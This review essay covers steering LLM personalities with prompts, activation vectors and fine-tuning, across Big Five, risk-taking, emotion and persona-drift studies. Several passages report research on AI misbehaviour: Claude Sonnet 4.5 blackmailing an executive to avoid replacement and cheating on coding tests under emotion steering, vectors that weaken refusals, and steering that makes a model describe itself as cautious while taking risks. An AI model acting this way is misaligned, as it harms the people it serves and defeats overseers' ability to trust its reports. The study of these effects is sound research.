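Steering all layers could outperform the prompt, but it made the text barely readable. The prompts controlled the emotion's intensity poorly. With "very intense" in the instructions, the prompt with examples produced the emotion 86.9% of the time, and with "very little" it still did so 76.6% of the time. A differently worded template gave a much wider range, from 24.4% to 86.1%, so some of this weakness comes from the wording.

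For personality, the two papers disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Banayeeanzade and colleagues tested models with a fixed-answer questionnaire, open-ended situations and short essays. Prompting performed best across the five traits as a whole, but for extraversion, a vector added to a narrow band of layers matched or exceeded the best prompt on both the situations and the essays. The essay result is weak evidence because the classifier that scored the essays identified the writer's traits correctly only 61% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing. The result on situations is more informative because Blas and colleagues used the same kind of test.

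### Strengths and layers

Blas and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to how the studies searched for a steering strength. Banayeeanzade and colleagues scaled their vectors to length one and, to steer emotions, needed strengths of 3 to 9 on Llama 3.1 70B, 20 to 40 on Qwen3 4B and 1,000 to 1,800 on Gemma 3 4B. Someone who stopped at 40 would conclude that steering has no effect on Gemma. But Banayeeanzade and colleagues did find those large values, so a narrow search can't fully explain their result.

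The required strength also depends on the trait. To reach a trait score of 60 out of 100 on Qwen3 8B, Jin and colleagues needed settings of 1.22 for evil, 0.87 for sycophancy and 0.61 for hallucination. Their trained method replaces the fixed vector with a small network that takes a description of the trait and computes how to change each activation. They measure the trait score at several strengths, fit a curve that never decreases, and use it to find the setting for a requested score. On new questions, the average score missed the requested one by 4.7 to 6.2 points. An operator could calibrate an ordinary vector the same way, although some scores will be unreachable at any strength. Across seven traits, each model could reach only 14 to 22 of the 28 requested scores.

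A good vector can also score poorly if it is applied at the wrong layer. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (*PERSONA*, 2026) tried vectors for the high and low ends of the Big Five traits at five layers of Qwen2.5-7B, all at strength 1. Steering towards carelessness scored 84.4 out of 100 at layer 20, but only 15.6 at layer 15 and 17.5 at layer 25. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) notes that most methods use one fixed layer or a narrow range for every trait, and instead selects layers separately for each trait.

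### The text behind the vector

A better explanation for the conflict is the text used to build the vectors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues built their personality vectors from statements that the model accepts or rejects with a "Yes" or "No". Blas and colleagues compared six kinds of vector. On open-ended situations, the full-statement mean difference had the strongest effect in 89.5% of cases, compared with 1.2% for the yes/no mean difference. The gap was much smaller on the fixed-answer questionnaire, at 47.3% to 28.6%.

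Short answers understandably produce poor vectors for open-ended replies, because the activation for "Yes" has to represent agreement whatever the user asked, while the activations for a full sentence also reflect its vocabulary and attitude. Cao and colleagues found a similar weakness in vectors built from lettered answers. The two teams' yes/no vectors may still have differed, since Banayeeanzade and colleagues got their best emotion vectors by averaging over the user's words as well as the model's. The same averaging would have put some of the statement's content into a yes/no vector.

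Blas and colleagues also credit the mean difference itself, arguing that classifiers can distort the direction, but their results don't establish this. All four kinds of classifier vector came from the yes/no activations, and they won between 0.5% and 2.1% of the open-ended cases, about the same as the mean difference from those activations. In *The Steerable Self*, a comparison on small Llama models, mean differences raised judges' scores by about 25% at the best layer and worked in both directions, whereas classifier vectors had no reliable effect. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that neither method was consistently better.

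### The choice of prompt

The two studies also used different prompts. In the earlier study, the strongest prompt for extraversion contained example statements, and it separated extraverted from introverted replies more widely than a descriptive paragraph did. Blas and colleagues compared their vectors only with the descriptive paragraph, so their vector may not have beaten the best available prompt. Testing both prompts against the full-statement vector on Llama 3.1 8B, which both teams used, would show how much the choice of prompt affects the comparison.

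With the prompt that included examples, nearly every extraverted reply to the open-ended situations received the top rating of 5, so such a prompt would be hard to use for making a chatbot only slightly more outgoing. The vectors of Blas and colleagues offered better control. As the steering strength rose from zero to its best value, the target trait rose almost linearly (R² of at least 0.85) in 89% of 130 cases.

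### When the prompt and the vector disagree

In *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs*, Frising and Balcells (2025) found that a personality description in the prompt could cancel steering completely. They asked Llama 3.3 70B to complete a 50-item Big Five questionnaire as each of 406 fictional characters and to explain each answer. They then gave the model these explanations as character descriptions, recorded its activations, and used linear regression to find the directions that best predicted the questionnaire scores.

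In a test of the extraversion vector, the model had to pick the five statements that suited it best from a list of five extraverted and five introverted ones. As the steering strength rose from −0.4 to 0.4, its choices shifted in steps from introverted to extraverted. When a description of an extraverted character was added to the system prompt, the model made extraverted choices at every strength. In open-ended replies, the researchers saw little effect of steering even without the description, though they judged this only by reading the outputs.

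This seems to contradict both the success of the hybrid and the experiment of Kirk and colleagues, whose vector kept working when users asked for another style. The hybrid result is easy to reconcile, because its prompt and vector always pushed in the same direction. A more general explanation is where the researchers added the vector. Frising and Balcells added it only at the last token of the input. Blas and colleagues added theirs at every token of the reply, and steering became weaker when they skipped every other token. Frising and Balcells also steered all layers at once, which limited them to strengths of up to 0.4 because the text turned into gibberish beyond that.

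Their result shows that a description in the prompt outweighs a vector applied briefly. It doesn't show what happens when a vector acts on the whole reply and the prompt asks for the opposite. A furniture shop could easily create such a conflict by adding an extraversion vector to a chatbot whose system prompt still describes a reserved expert.

### A near tie with fine-tuning

Feng and colleagues built their vectors with Anthropic's pipeline and tested them on PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions for each Big Five trait. A judge model rates on a scale of 1 to 5 how strongly replies show each end of a trait, and the two ratings add up to a maximum of 10. All results in the table are for Llama 3 8B.

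| Method | Average | Openness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 9.61 | 9.66 | 9.42 |
| Trait vectors | 9.60 | 9.81 | 9.79 |
| Personality Prompting | 9.43 | 9.21 | 9.54 |
| Prompt with one adjective | 8.39 | 6.31 | 7.18 |
| Activation addition | 8.20 | 8.52 | 8.90 |

The last row is the earlier vector method of Turner and colleagues. It differs from the trait vectors by 1.4 points, while the trait vectors and Personality Prompting differ by only 0.17. On this benchmark, the quality of the vector mattered more than the choice between a vector and a detailed prompt.

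The top scores are so close to 10 that the benchmark can hardly separate them. The vectors exceed fine-tuning on three of the five traits, although Feng and colleagues call fine-tuning, which they tested with only one training recipe, the upper bound. The figures for the one-adjective prompt are also doubtful. In a more detailed breakdown, that prompt scores 4.77 for nervous and 4.77 for calm. These add up to 9.54, which the summary lists as the score for Personality Prompting, so one of the labels must be wrong.

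An average score over both ends of every trait is misleading for a business, because half of it measures how well a method makes a chatbot careless, antagonistic or otherwise unlike what most operators want. Feng and colleagues scored each end of each trait separately on Qwen2.5-7B, from 0 to 100.

| Vector | Unsteered | Strength 1 | Strength 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
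| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

Training had already made the model dependable and compassionate, so steering toward those traits could add little. A shop would notice a difference from the outgoing vector but almost none from the dependable one. The self-interested vector also had little effect here, perhaps because safety training counteracts it. Yet on PersonalityBench, with Llama 3 8B and a different judge, steering toward the same end of the agreeableness scale scored 4.75 out of 5. How easily a trait can be steered may therefore depend on the model and the test.

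Some vectors changed how the model handled harmful requests. Unsteered Qwen2.5-7B gave unsafe answers to 25.3% of the harmful prompts in the AdvBench benchmark. The inventive vector raised this to 29.8%, and its opposite, a preference for routine, lowered it to 20.5%. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that steering Llama 3.1 8B towards agreeableness made it agree with stereotypes more often. An operator could easily overlook these effects because neither trait sounds risky.

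### Combining traits

In *Controllable and explainable personality sliders for LLMs at inference time*, Hoppe, Khachaturov and colleagues (2026) wanted to give users a separate slider for each Big Five trait. They first trained a separate classifier for each trait and added the resulting vectors one after another at successive layers. The text became incoherent before the traits had changed much.

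They attribute this to a mismatch between training and use. Suppose the extraversion vector acts at layer 12 and the agreeableness vector at layer 16. The agreeableness classifier learned from ordinary activations, but once the extraversion slider is on, layer 16 receives activations unlike any in its training data. Their remedy, sequential adaptive steering, trains the vectors in order:

1. Train the extraversion vector on ordinary activations.
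2. Run the model with that vector at random strengths and record the activations at the layer for agreeableness.
3. Mix these with unsteered activations and train the agreeableness vector on both.
4. Repeat for each further trait, with all the earlier vectors active at random strengths.

To choose each layer, they project the activations for high and low examples of a trait onto a line and compare the gap between the two groups with the spread within them:

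Fisher ratio = (high average − low average)² / (high variance + low variance)

If the two groups at one layer have averages of 3 and 1 and variances of 1 and 1, the ratio of the squared gap to the summed variances is 4/2 = 2. If another layer has averages of 6 and 1 but variances of 10 and 15, its ratio is 25/25 = 1. The method picks the first layer because its groups overlap less, even though the gap between their averages is smaller.

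On Llama 3 8B, the adapted vectors moved the model towards high extraversion, low agreeableness and high neuroticism, while the other two traits stayed near neutral. The paper describes these vectors as orthogonal, but the training only shows the classifier shifted examples. It doesn't force the vectors to be at right angles, unlike the orthogonalisation used for warmth and sycophancy. The evidence is narrow because the main test covered a single profile and limited replies to 20 tokens. That is long enough to show a change of tone, but too short to show whether a chatbot stays coherent in a longer answer, such as an explanation of a returns policy.

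Feng and colleagues had more success with simple addition. They held an outgoing vector at a strength of 1 and varied a compassionate vector from −1 to 2. Agreeableness rose from 85.3 to 98.4, while extraversion changed only from 84.2 to 86.1. Three differences in method might explain why addition failed for Hoppe and colleagues. Feng and colleagues combined two vectors instead of three, used mean differences instead of classifiers, and added everything at one layer, so no vector acted on activations that an earlier one had already shifted.

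Some of their vectors still overlap a great deal. The calm and dependable vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.751, and the outgoing and careless vectors have one of 0.635, which is a concern for a shop that wants its chatbot to be outgoing and careful with orders. The team tested the effect of overlap on the nervous and careless vectors, which have a similarity of 0.601. Steering only towards nervousness, at a strength of 2, raised nervousness by 83.8 points and carelessness by 15.4. This side effect was smaller than the vectors' similarity would suggest, but it still raised the chatbot's carelessness score from 2.8 to 18.2.

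The side effect was also predictable in one test. At a strength of 1, the inventive vector raised carelessness by 0.7 points and the nervous vector raised it by 7.7. Together they raised it by 8.4, exactly the sum. But when Zeng and colleagues combined 19 traits in pairs, two vectors sometimes weakened each other, so this one result is not enough to assume that the effects of all traits add up.

Blas and colleagues steered one of the five traits at a time and measured side effects on the other four. The average correlation between changes in the target trait and changes in the others was 0.4 in Qwen3 8B and 0.7 in Gemma 3 12B. These correlations measure how consistently the other traits moved with the target, but not how far they moved, so the side effects could still be small.

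Human psychology did not reliably predict the direction of the side effects. In people, agreeableness, conscientiousness and calmness tend to go together, as do extraversion and openness. Only 46% of the patterns that Blas and colleagues checked matched these expectations, and no model matched all of them, so an operator who makes a chatbot more agreeable can't assume it will also become more conscientious.

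### Adjusting the mix for each reply

Feng and colleagues also tried changing the vectors during a conversation. Before each reply, the model reads the persona's description and the latest message and assigns each Big Five trait a strength between −2 and 2. The software ignores values of 0.5 or less, adds up the remaining vectors and applies the result while the model writes. In one scenario, a food truck owner with a long queue and a failing generator is invited to join a trade association. The unsteered model politely weighs the offer, while the steered one sounds harried and says it can barely keep up.

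Across 800 scenarios, a judge preferred the steered replies in 73% to 91% of comparisons, depending on the model. The exact strengths mattered, since limiting Qwen2.5-7B to −1, 0 or 1 for each trait lowered its win rate from 83.4% to 75.2%.

However, only the steered model had an extra step for working out which mood suited the situation, and some of the improvement may come from that step. A fairer control would have the model describe the right mood in words, then reply with that description in the prompt. If the control did as well, the operator could get the same benefit from prompting alone.

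### Trained character

The Big Five studies disagree about fine-tuning almost as much as they do about prompts and vectors. Feng and colleagues found that fine-tuning performed as well as vectors. Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that fine-tuned models did well on the extraversion questionnaire but fell behind on open-ended situations and essays. In Hoppe and colleagues' comparison, a model trained with direct preference optimisation was almost indistinguishable from the original. That training probably went wrong, so the result is weak evidence of what fine-tuning can achieve.

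Maiya and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, tested a more thorough kind of training, closer to what AI companies use to shape their assistants. They trained three open-weight models on 11 personas, including a humorous, a deeply caring and a malevolent one. For each persona, they used a written set of principles, called a constitution, and texts in which the model reflects on its own character. The trained personas were more robust to adversarial prompts than personas set by system prompts or activation steering, and their replies were more coherent and realistic. Training had little or no effect on scores on common benchmarks of general ability.

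This advantage is compatible with the near tie on PersonalityBench because the tasks differ. PersonalityBench measures one trait at a time in answers to single questions, whereas Maiya and colleagues trained whole characters and then tried to make the models drop them. Steering also seems to be weakest at whole characters. *What Can We Actually Steer?* found that vectors work well for simple style cues but much less well for complete identities.

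A trained character is harder to adjust afterwards. Hoppe and colleagues point out that each combination of high and low trait settings would need its own model. For the Big Five that means 2⁵ = 32 models, whereas a slider for each trait needs only five vectors. A furniture shop whose chatbot has one fixed persona needs only one trained model, so the number of models matters mainly to services that offer many personas or let users choose their own.

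## Whether a steered trait carries over into behaviour

The Big Five comparisons scored models on questionnaires, essays and statements about what they would do in a given situation, not on their actions. If a furniture shop steers its chatbot towards caution and lets it approve refunds, the shop needs to know whether the chatbot will approve them more carefully or only sound more careful.

### One vector, two questionnaires and two gambles

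Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, tested whether steering a model's willingness to take risks carries over into its behaviour. They added the same vector, at the same layers and strength, while a model filled in a questionnaire and, in a separate session, while it gambled. They used four open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters: Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1, OLMo 3 and Ministral 3.

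Psychologists developed both gambling tasks for people. In the Columbia Card Task, the model reads a description of 32 face-down cards that includes the number of loss cards. Each gain card earns points, but a loss card brings a large penalty and ends the round. The model gives in advance the number of cards it would turn over. In the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, it gives the number of times it would pump up a balloon. Each pump earns money, but the balloon bursts at an unknown point.

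One questionnaire, the BFI-44, measures the Big Five personality traits and has no questions about risk. The team combined its scores into the profile that research on humans associates with risk-taking: high openness and extraversion, and low conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism. In the other, DOSPERT, respondents rate how likely they are to do each of 30 risky things, including gambling.

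The team read the probabilities that the model gave to the possible answers. For the cards, the score was

score = log(probability of more than 16 cards / probability of 16 or fewer)

If the chance of more than 16 cards rises from 40% to 60%, this score goes up by 0.81. To measure a vector's effect, the team added it, subtracted it, and took the difference between the two scores. They then divided this difference by the standard deviation of the differences that eight random vectors produced in the same model. For example, if that standard deviation was 0.1 and a risk vector produced a difference of 0.5, the effect would be 5. An effect had to exceed about 3.5 to count.

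They built vectors in nine ways, which the table sorts by the source of the contrast. The numbers are median effects.

| Source of the vector | Example of the risk-seeking side | Gambling tasks | Questionnaires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task instructions | An order to turn over as many cards as possible | 6.2 | 6.9 on BFI-44, 33.4 on DOSPERT |
| The model's own choices | Rounds in which it chose many cards | 42.1 | 1.8 |
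| Descriptions of a risk-taker | Someone who seeks thrills and adventure | 0.7 | 6.6 |
| Big Five profile | Someone outgoing, curious and careless | 0.4 | 8.9 |

Vectors derived from the two kinds of personality description exceeded the threshold in 31 of 40 questionnaire tests but in none of the 40 gambling tests. Vectors derived from the model's own choices exceeded it in all 16 gambling tests, but their typical effect on the questionnaires was no larger than random vectors could produce.

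Even when the team raised the steering strength to eight times its usual value for most of the methods, the personality vectors had almost no average effect on the gambles. At higher strengths, some of them made Qwen more cautious with the cards, although they were meant to make it less cautious.

The gap also appears with prompting. When the team put the same descriptions in a system prompt, the models' answers moved a median of 11 times as far as they did under steering, but only about 15% of the movement was in the gambles. With task instructions in the prompt, 51% of the movement was in the gambles. A company that writes "You are a careful assistant" in its persona prompt therefore faces much the same problem as one that steers.

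### What the geometry shows

Task instructions seem to be the exception, because they changed both kinds of answer. But a vector built from an instruction to turn over as many cards as possible might just make the model more likely to choose bigger numbers, since the instruction also mentions large quantities. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues built 12 vectors for such shortcuts, including quantity words and answer formats, and removed their directions from each steering vector. For example, removing a shortcut that lies along (1, 0) from the steering vector (3, 4) leaves (0, 4).

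The instruction vectors kept only 32% of their effect on the gambles, and that effect no longer exceeded the threshold at any steering strength. Vectors from the model's own choices kept 74% of their effect.

Those own-choice vectors may not represent a willingness to take risks either. The team built them by comparing rounds in which the model chose many cards with rounds in which it chose few, but the rounds also differed in their stakes and number of loss cards. The vectors could therefore encode how good a round is to bet on. Consistent with this, vectors from one task kept only 7% of their effect on the other, although both tasks reward risk-taking.

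Vectors that moved the same kind of answer tended to point in similar directions, while those that moved different kinds were nearly at right angles to each other. The own-choice vectors kept 92% of their effect on the gambles after the directions that moved questionnaire answers were removed from them. The paper concludes that the gap comes from the model's representations, not from asking in two different ways.

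The result is solid for the nine methods tested, but an optimiser such as BiPO might still find a direction that moves both. The personality-description vectors were also extracted from neutral passages and the own-choice vectors from the moment of decision, which could have contributed to the angles between them. This can't be the whole explanation, because the methods ranked in a broadly similar order with prompts, which involve no extraction.

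An operator can also make a model's questionnaire answers agree with its gambling, or contradict it, by mixing a vector that moves the gambles with one that moves the questionnaire answers. Adding the two in equal parts and rescaling to length one shifted both towards risk or both towards caution in 91% of cases. Subtracting the questionnaire vector instead made the model describe itself as more cautious while gambling more, or the other way round, in 77% of cases, with rates from 69% to 89% across the four models. These figures count only the direction of each change, so some of the contradictions may have been slight.

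On the balloon task, the models gave only about 4% of their probability to valid answers, so those scores describe replies they would rarely write. The card task is better evidence because the figure there was 98%. Each test was also a single decision, with no chance to reason first. People show a similar gap between self-report and behaviour. In a large study that Kocielnik and colleagues cite, self-reported appetite for risk was only weakly related to behaviour in tasks like these, so even a vector that captured the human trait perfectly might not change the card choices much.

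### From a steering strength to a gift of $55

Other personality vectors have also changed a model's decisions. *Persona Vectors in Games* used Anthropic's pipeline to build an altruism vector for Qwen 2.5-7B from its answers to 50 moral dilemmas about topics such as charity and helping colleagues.

In the Dictator Game, the prompt gives the model $100 and asks how much it will hand to another player, who has no say. The software adds the altruism vector at layer 20 while the model writes its decision and a short reason. A judge model then extracts the dollar amount and rates the reply's altruism from 0 to 100.

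In this case, steering changed both the model's choice and the reasons it gave. The model gave $15 on average without steering and $55 at a steering strength of 3. Between those two settings, the word "utility" fell from 0.2 to 0.02 uses per reply, while "kind" rose from 0.02 to 1.1.

Steering away from altruism worked less well. Gifts shrank slightly as the strength fell to −2, but stronger negative steering made the model more generous again. One explanation proposed in the paper is that altruism and selfishness may not be opposite ends of one direction. Any large disturbance might also increase the gifts, in which case some of the rise to $55 has nothing to do with altruism. Steering with random vectors of the same length would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the study's only comparison was with no steering.

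In other games, steering changed the model's words more than the amount of money it gave. When the model had to compensate someone for an earlier loss, raising the steering strength from 0 to 5 tripled the altruism rating but increased the payment by only half. In the Trust Game, the model decides how much to invest with a partner who has previously kept everything. As steering with a forgiveness vector got stronger, the judge rated the replies as more forgiving, but the model sent less money. It wrote about rebuilding confidence gradually and sent about $30 as a measured first step. Anyone relying on the judge's score alone would have concluded that the vector worked.

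Differences in steering strength, training material and response length may explain why an altruism vector changed gifts when risk vectors did not change gambles. The gift of $55 came at three times the full mean difference. One of the nine methods Kocielnik and colleagues tested also followed Anthropic's pipeline, so the recipe doesn't explain the different results, but they did not test that method at higher strengths. The altruism vector's training material was also closer to its test, because answers about giving money to charity have much in common with the Dictator Game, whereas a description of a thrill-seeker contains nothing about cards. Finally, the model in the games wrote out its reasons, so the vector could act on many more tokens than in a single-number answer.

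### Emotion vectors and conduct in Claude Sonnet 4.5

When a model reasons at length before acting, steering can affect behaviour that seems unrelated to the vector's name. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied this in Claude Sonnet 4.5.

For each of 171 emotions, they asked the model for 1,200 short stories about characters who felt that emotion, without naming it. They averaged the activations over each emotion's stories and subtracted the average across all the emotions. They then removed the directions along which activations varied most in emotionally neutral conversations. They stress that the resulting vectors represent concepts of emotions and don't imply that the model feels anything.

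Steering with the vectors changed the model's stated preferences. The team had the model choose between two activities at a time from a set of 64, ranging from formatting spreadsheets to helping defraud elderly people, and used its choices to give each activity an Elo rating, as in chess. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. These changes imply that the model would pick a steered activity over one that had the same rating before steering 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% of the time with the "hostile" vector.

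The team studied behaviour using tests that Anthropic had designed to provoke misconduct. In one, the model manages email at a fictional company, learns that another system will replace it, and discovers a secret that it could use to blackmail the executive in charge. In another, it must write code to pass tests that no honest solution can pass, so it has to either cheat or admit failure. The table gives the blackmail rate in one version of the email scenario and the cheating rate on one coding task. The steering strength was 0.05, or 5% of the typical length of an activation.

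| Steering | Blackmail | Cheating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Towards desperation | 72% | 100% |
| Away from desperation | 0% | 0% |
| Towards calm | 0% | 0% |
| Away from calm | 66% | 100% |

Across seven coding tasks, cheating rose from about 5% to about 70% as the strength of the desperation vector went from −0.1 to 0.1.

By comparison, steering towards either happiness or sadness reduced blackmail, so neither a general disturbance to the model nor unpleasant emotion in general explains the increase. Steering towards anger raised the blackmail rate at low strengths and lowered it at high ones, but the drop was not an improvement, because the model exposed the secret to the whole company instead of using it as leverage.

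The effects of steering were not always visible in the text. When the team steered the model away from calm, it wrote in capitals and discussed cheating openly. But it could cheat in its usual even tone when they steered it towards desperation, so an operator would have found no signs of desperation in such transcripts.

The blackmail rates come from an earlier version of the model, because the finished one recognised the scenario as a test too often to blackmail anyone. The rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a released model would blackmail someone. It is more relevant to an operator that a small amount of steering can change behaviour substantially, with side effects that depend on the situation. Steering with the calm vector eliminated blackmail and cheating in these tests, but it made the model more sycophantic towards users who held false beliefs. The "happy" and "loving"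 vectors also made it more sycophantic, and steering away from any of the three made its replies harsher.

### Vectors that weaken refusals

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) asked whether steering with a vector could cause the same effect without retraining. They computed the average difference in activations between a model fine-tuned on insecure code and the original model, then used that difference to steer the original.

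In tests of six models on two sets of harmful requests, the original models gave answers that were both harmful and coherent to at most 4.3% of requests. With steering, the rate was 11% to 58% on one set and 15% to 62% on the other. Every steered model did worse than its fine-tuned counterpart.

Stronger steering did not always make this worse. On Qwen3.5-27B, the rate rose from 0.3% at a low strength to 37% at a moderate one, then fell to zero at the highest. It fell because only 4 of 313 answers at that strength were still coherent, not because the model had become safe again.

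As a control, the team built vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code, and these caused no comparable increase. Cao, Lou and colleagues therefore don't regard steering as unsafe in itself. Their title is somewhat broader than what they measured. Both test sets consist of requests that a model should refuse, so the results show a loss of refusals. Emergent misalignment in the original sense also covers bad behaviour that nobody asks for, which a model can show while still refusing harmful requests.

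Even a vector with a harmless purpose, not just one derived from insecure code, can make a model less safe. *Safety Cost of Steering Vectors Is Separable and Reducible* (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B towards shorter answers and found that more attempts to obtain harmful answers succeeded. Vectors for sycophancy and for preferring immediate rewards had the same effect. The paper also found that removing the part of the vector responsible often brought the success rate of these attempts below that of the unsteered model, while the intended effect stayed as strong or grew.

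Steering a persona can also make a model safer as a side effect. In the audit by Tang and colleagues, the overlap between persona vectors and refusals mostly had this effect, though sycophancy on Llama was an exception. An operator can't tell from a trait's name whether steering it will make a model safer or less safe.

*Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that steering with emotion vectors made Qwen models insert Chinese words into their replies and a Gemma model produce emoji. A customer would notice these side effects at once, but a weaker tendency to refuse harmful requests would show only when someone made one.

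### Questionnaire scores for a deployed persona

For a chatbot that only talks, a questionnaire score is somewhat useful because it shows that the vector changes how the model describes itself, and it lets an operator compare steering strengths quickly before running longer tests. A shop would still need to check the chatbot's replies to customers, since a model that rates itself as patient may not be patient when explaining how to attach a table leg for the third time.

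A chatbot's questionnaire score is a poor guide to its decisions. Kocielnik and colleagues found some vectors that changed the score without changing the model's choices, and others that did the reverse. Their mixtures of vectors show that someone with access to the activations could make a model report caution while taking more risks. An auditor who relied on the questionnaire could then approve a model that had become riskier.

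A shop that wants its chatbot to be careful with refunds could instead write a few hundred invented claims that vary in value and quality of evidence, and compare which ones the steered and unsteered chatbots approve. The test should include random vectors as a control, and harmful requests to check that the steered chatbot still refuses them. If the chatbot also offers discounts, the shop should test those separately, because little of the own-choice vectors' effect carried over from the card task to the balloon task.

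Fine-tuning may link a model's self-descriptions to its behaviour more closely than steering does. Kocielnik and colleagues cite earlier work in which models fine-tuned on risky choices described themselves as risk-seeking, without being trained on such descriptions. Kocielnik and colleagues' own-choice vectors, which also came from decisions, had no such effect. A questionnaire might therefore be more informative about a fine-tuned persona than a steered one, but an operator would have to confirm that against the model's decisions.

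## Keeping a persona stable through long conversations

Most of the tests so far scored a model's first reply or a single decision. But a shop's chatbot may change its manner over an hour-long conversation with a customer. Researchers call this movement away from the intended persona "persona drift". It affects both personas that an operator sets with a prompt and the default character that a developer trains into a model.

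### How persona prompts fade

*Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) reports that in 2024, Li and colleagues found significant drift within eight rounds of LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself. They suspected that the model attends less to the system prompt as the conversation gets longer.

Newer models also drift. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) ran 1,200 conversations with GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen 3.6 35B. Each model played a student with ADHD telling a friend about the school day, and wrote 14 of the 28 messages in each conversation. Four judge models rated every stretch of four messages on a symptom scale from 0 to 54. The last column of the table shows how much the remedies slowed the decline once they could take effect.

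| Remedy | First score | Last score | Reduction in decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 7.6 | |
| Two-sentence reminder, three times | 26.9 | 10.9 | 22% |
| Whole persona prompt repeated, three times | 26.3 | 13.2 | 35% |
| New instruction about the behaviours that had changed | 26.6 | 18.9 | 87% |

In the last remedy, a separate model compared the student's recent behaviour with its behaviour at the start and wrote a short correction. Monitoring helped when it determined the content of the correction, but gave no consistent benefit when it was used only to time a fixed reminder. The conversation itself might cause some of the decline, since a student who has already described the lost homework has less reason to bring it up again. It can't be the whole cause, though, because reminders slowed the decline.

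In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) had seven models play fictional characters, such as HAL 9000, for more than 100 rounds of conversation. The characters faded faster when users set tasks, such as planning a trip to Lyon, than when users asked the characters about themselves. As the characters faded, the replies became more like those of the same model with no persona. This happened even though every dialogue fitted within the model's context window, so the persona prompt was still part of the input. A furniture shop's customers mostly bring tasks, the condition in which the characters faded faster.

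A persona can also remain recognisable while losing influence over what the model does. *ANIMASK* (2026) had six models replay forty books and scripts in character, and found that the personas stayed present but the models' default behaviour limited how the characters acted.

Replacing the system prompt with a constant vector does not necessarily keep a persona stable. Xenos and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B over 20 turns and measured the share of replies that were fluent and still expressed a required concept. With a system prompt, the share fell from 91% to 71%. With an ordinary mean-difference vector, it fell from 36% to 10% because the model got stuck repeating itself. Their own method overtook the prompt by turn 20. The test used AxBench concepts, not mild traits such as warmth, for which a vector might last longer.

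### Vectors for 275 roles

A prompted persona tends to fade towards the model's default, but the default can drift as well. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for a direction that measures how far a model has moved from its trained character, which they call the Assistant. They built role vectors, each the average activation of a model while it plays one role, for Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B:

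1. With the help of Claude Sonnet 4, they listed 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and leviathan, and generated five system prompts for each.
2. Each model answered the same 240 questions under each of the five prompts, giving 1,200 replies per role.
3. A judge model sorted the replies into full role-play, partial role-play (where the model still identified as an AI) and no role-play.
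4. The team averaged the activations at the middle layer over all the tokens of the replies, separately for full and partial role-play. They dropped any group with fewer than ten replies.

This gave between 377 and 463 vectors per model. The team used principal component analysis to find the main differences among them. The method subtracts the average vector from each one and finds the direction along which they vary most. It then repeatedly finds the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to all the earlier ones.

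Suppose four role vectors, with their average subtracted, are (4, 1) for a reviewer, (2, −1) for a tutor, (−2, −1) for a bard and (−4, 1) for a ghost. The variance is 10 in the first coordinate and 1 in the second. The first principal component is therefore (1, 0), and it accounts for 10/11, or 91%, of the variation. Someone then has to interpret this direction by looking at the roles at each end.

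In the real models, 4 to 19 components accounted for 70% of the variation. The first component ranged from roles such as reviewer, evaluator and consultant to roles such as bard, ghost and bohemian, and it ordered the roles very similarly in all three models (correlations above 0.92). The default Assistant lay close to one extreme of this component but in the middle range of the others. Lu and colleagues concluded that the main difference between roles is how much they resemble the Assistant.

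They then defined the Assistant Axis more directly, as a mean difference:

Assistant Axis = average default activation − average of the full role-play vectors

At the middle layer, the mean difference had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component in every model tested. The researchers recommend using the mean difference because the first component may not have the same meaning in other models. In Llama 3.1 70B, for example, the first component did not clearly separate Assistant-like roles from the rest.

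Steering along the axis changed the models' behaviour as expected. When a prompt told Qwen to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it named the Alibaba laboratory that developed it. When steered away from the Assistant, it instead described being born in São Paulo. Stronger steering in this direction made the models' responses mystical and theatrical.

The axis seems to exist before a model is trained to be the Assistant. Adding it to pre-trained versions of Gemma and Llama, which had not been trained as chatbots, made them more likely to complete "My job is to" as a therapist or consultant would.

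### Therapy, philosophy and coding

To measure drift, Lu and colleagues had Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 play human users. Each simulated user held 100 conversations of up to 15 turns with every tested model on each of four subjects. The tested models had no system prompt.

Coding conversations kept all three models near the Assistant end. Writing conversations mostly did too, though Gemma drifted somewhat, probably because users asked for particular creative voices. Therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI moved every model towards the role-playing end. Llama moved furthest in the philosophical discussions.

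A reply's position on the axis depended mostly on what the user had just written, so "drift" is misleading if it suggests a slow slide. The content of the user's latest message explained 53% to 77% of the variation in the next reply's position, but only about 10% of the variation in how far that position moved from the previous reply. A therapy conversation may stay far from the Assistant largely because one emotional message follows another.

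Practical questions can also return a model to its Assistant persona. In one conversation, Qwen played an information broker who deals in insider trading, and it readily gave unethical advice. After several ordinary requests for explanations, it returned to the Assistant's range and refused a question about fake passports in half of the repeated runs.

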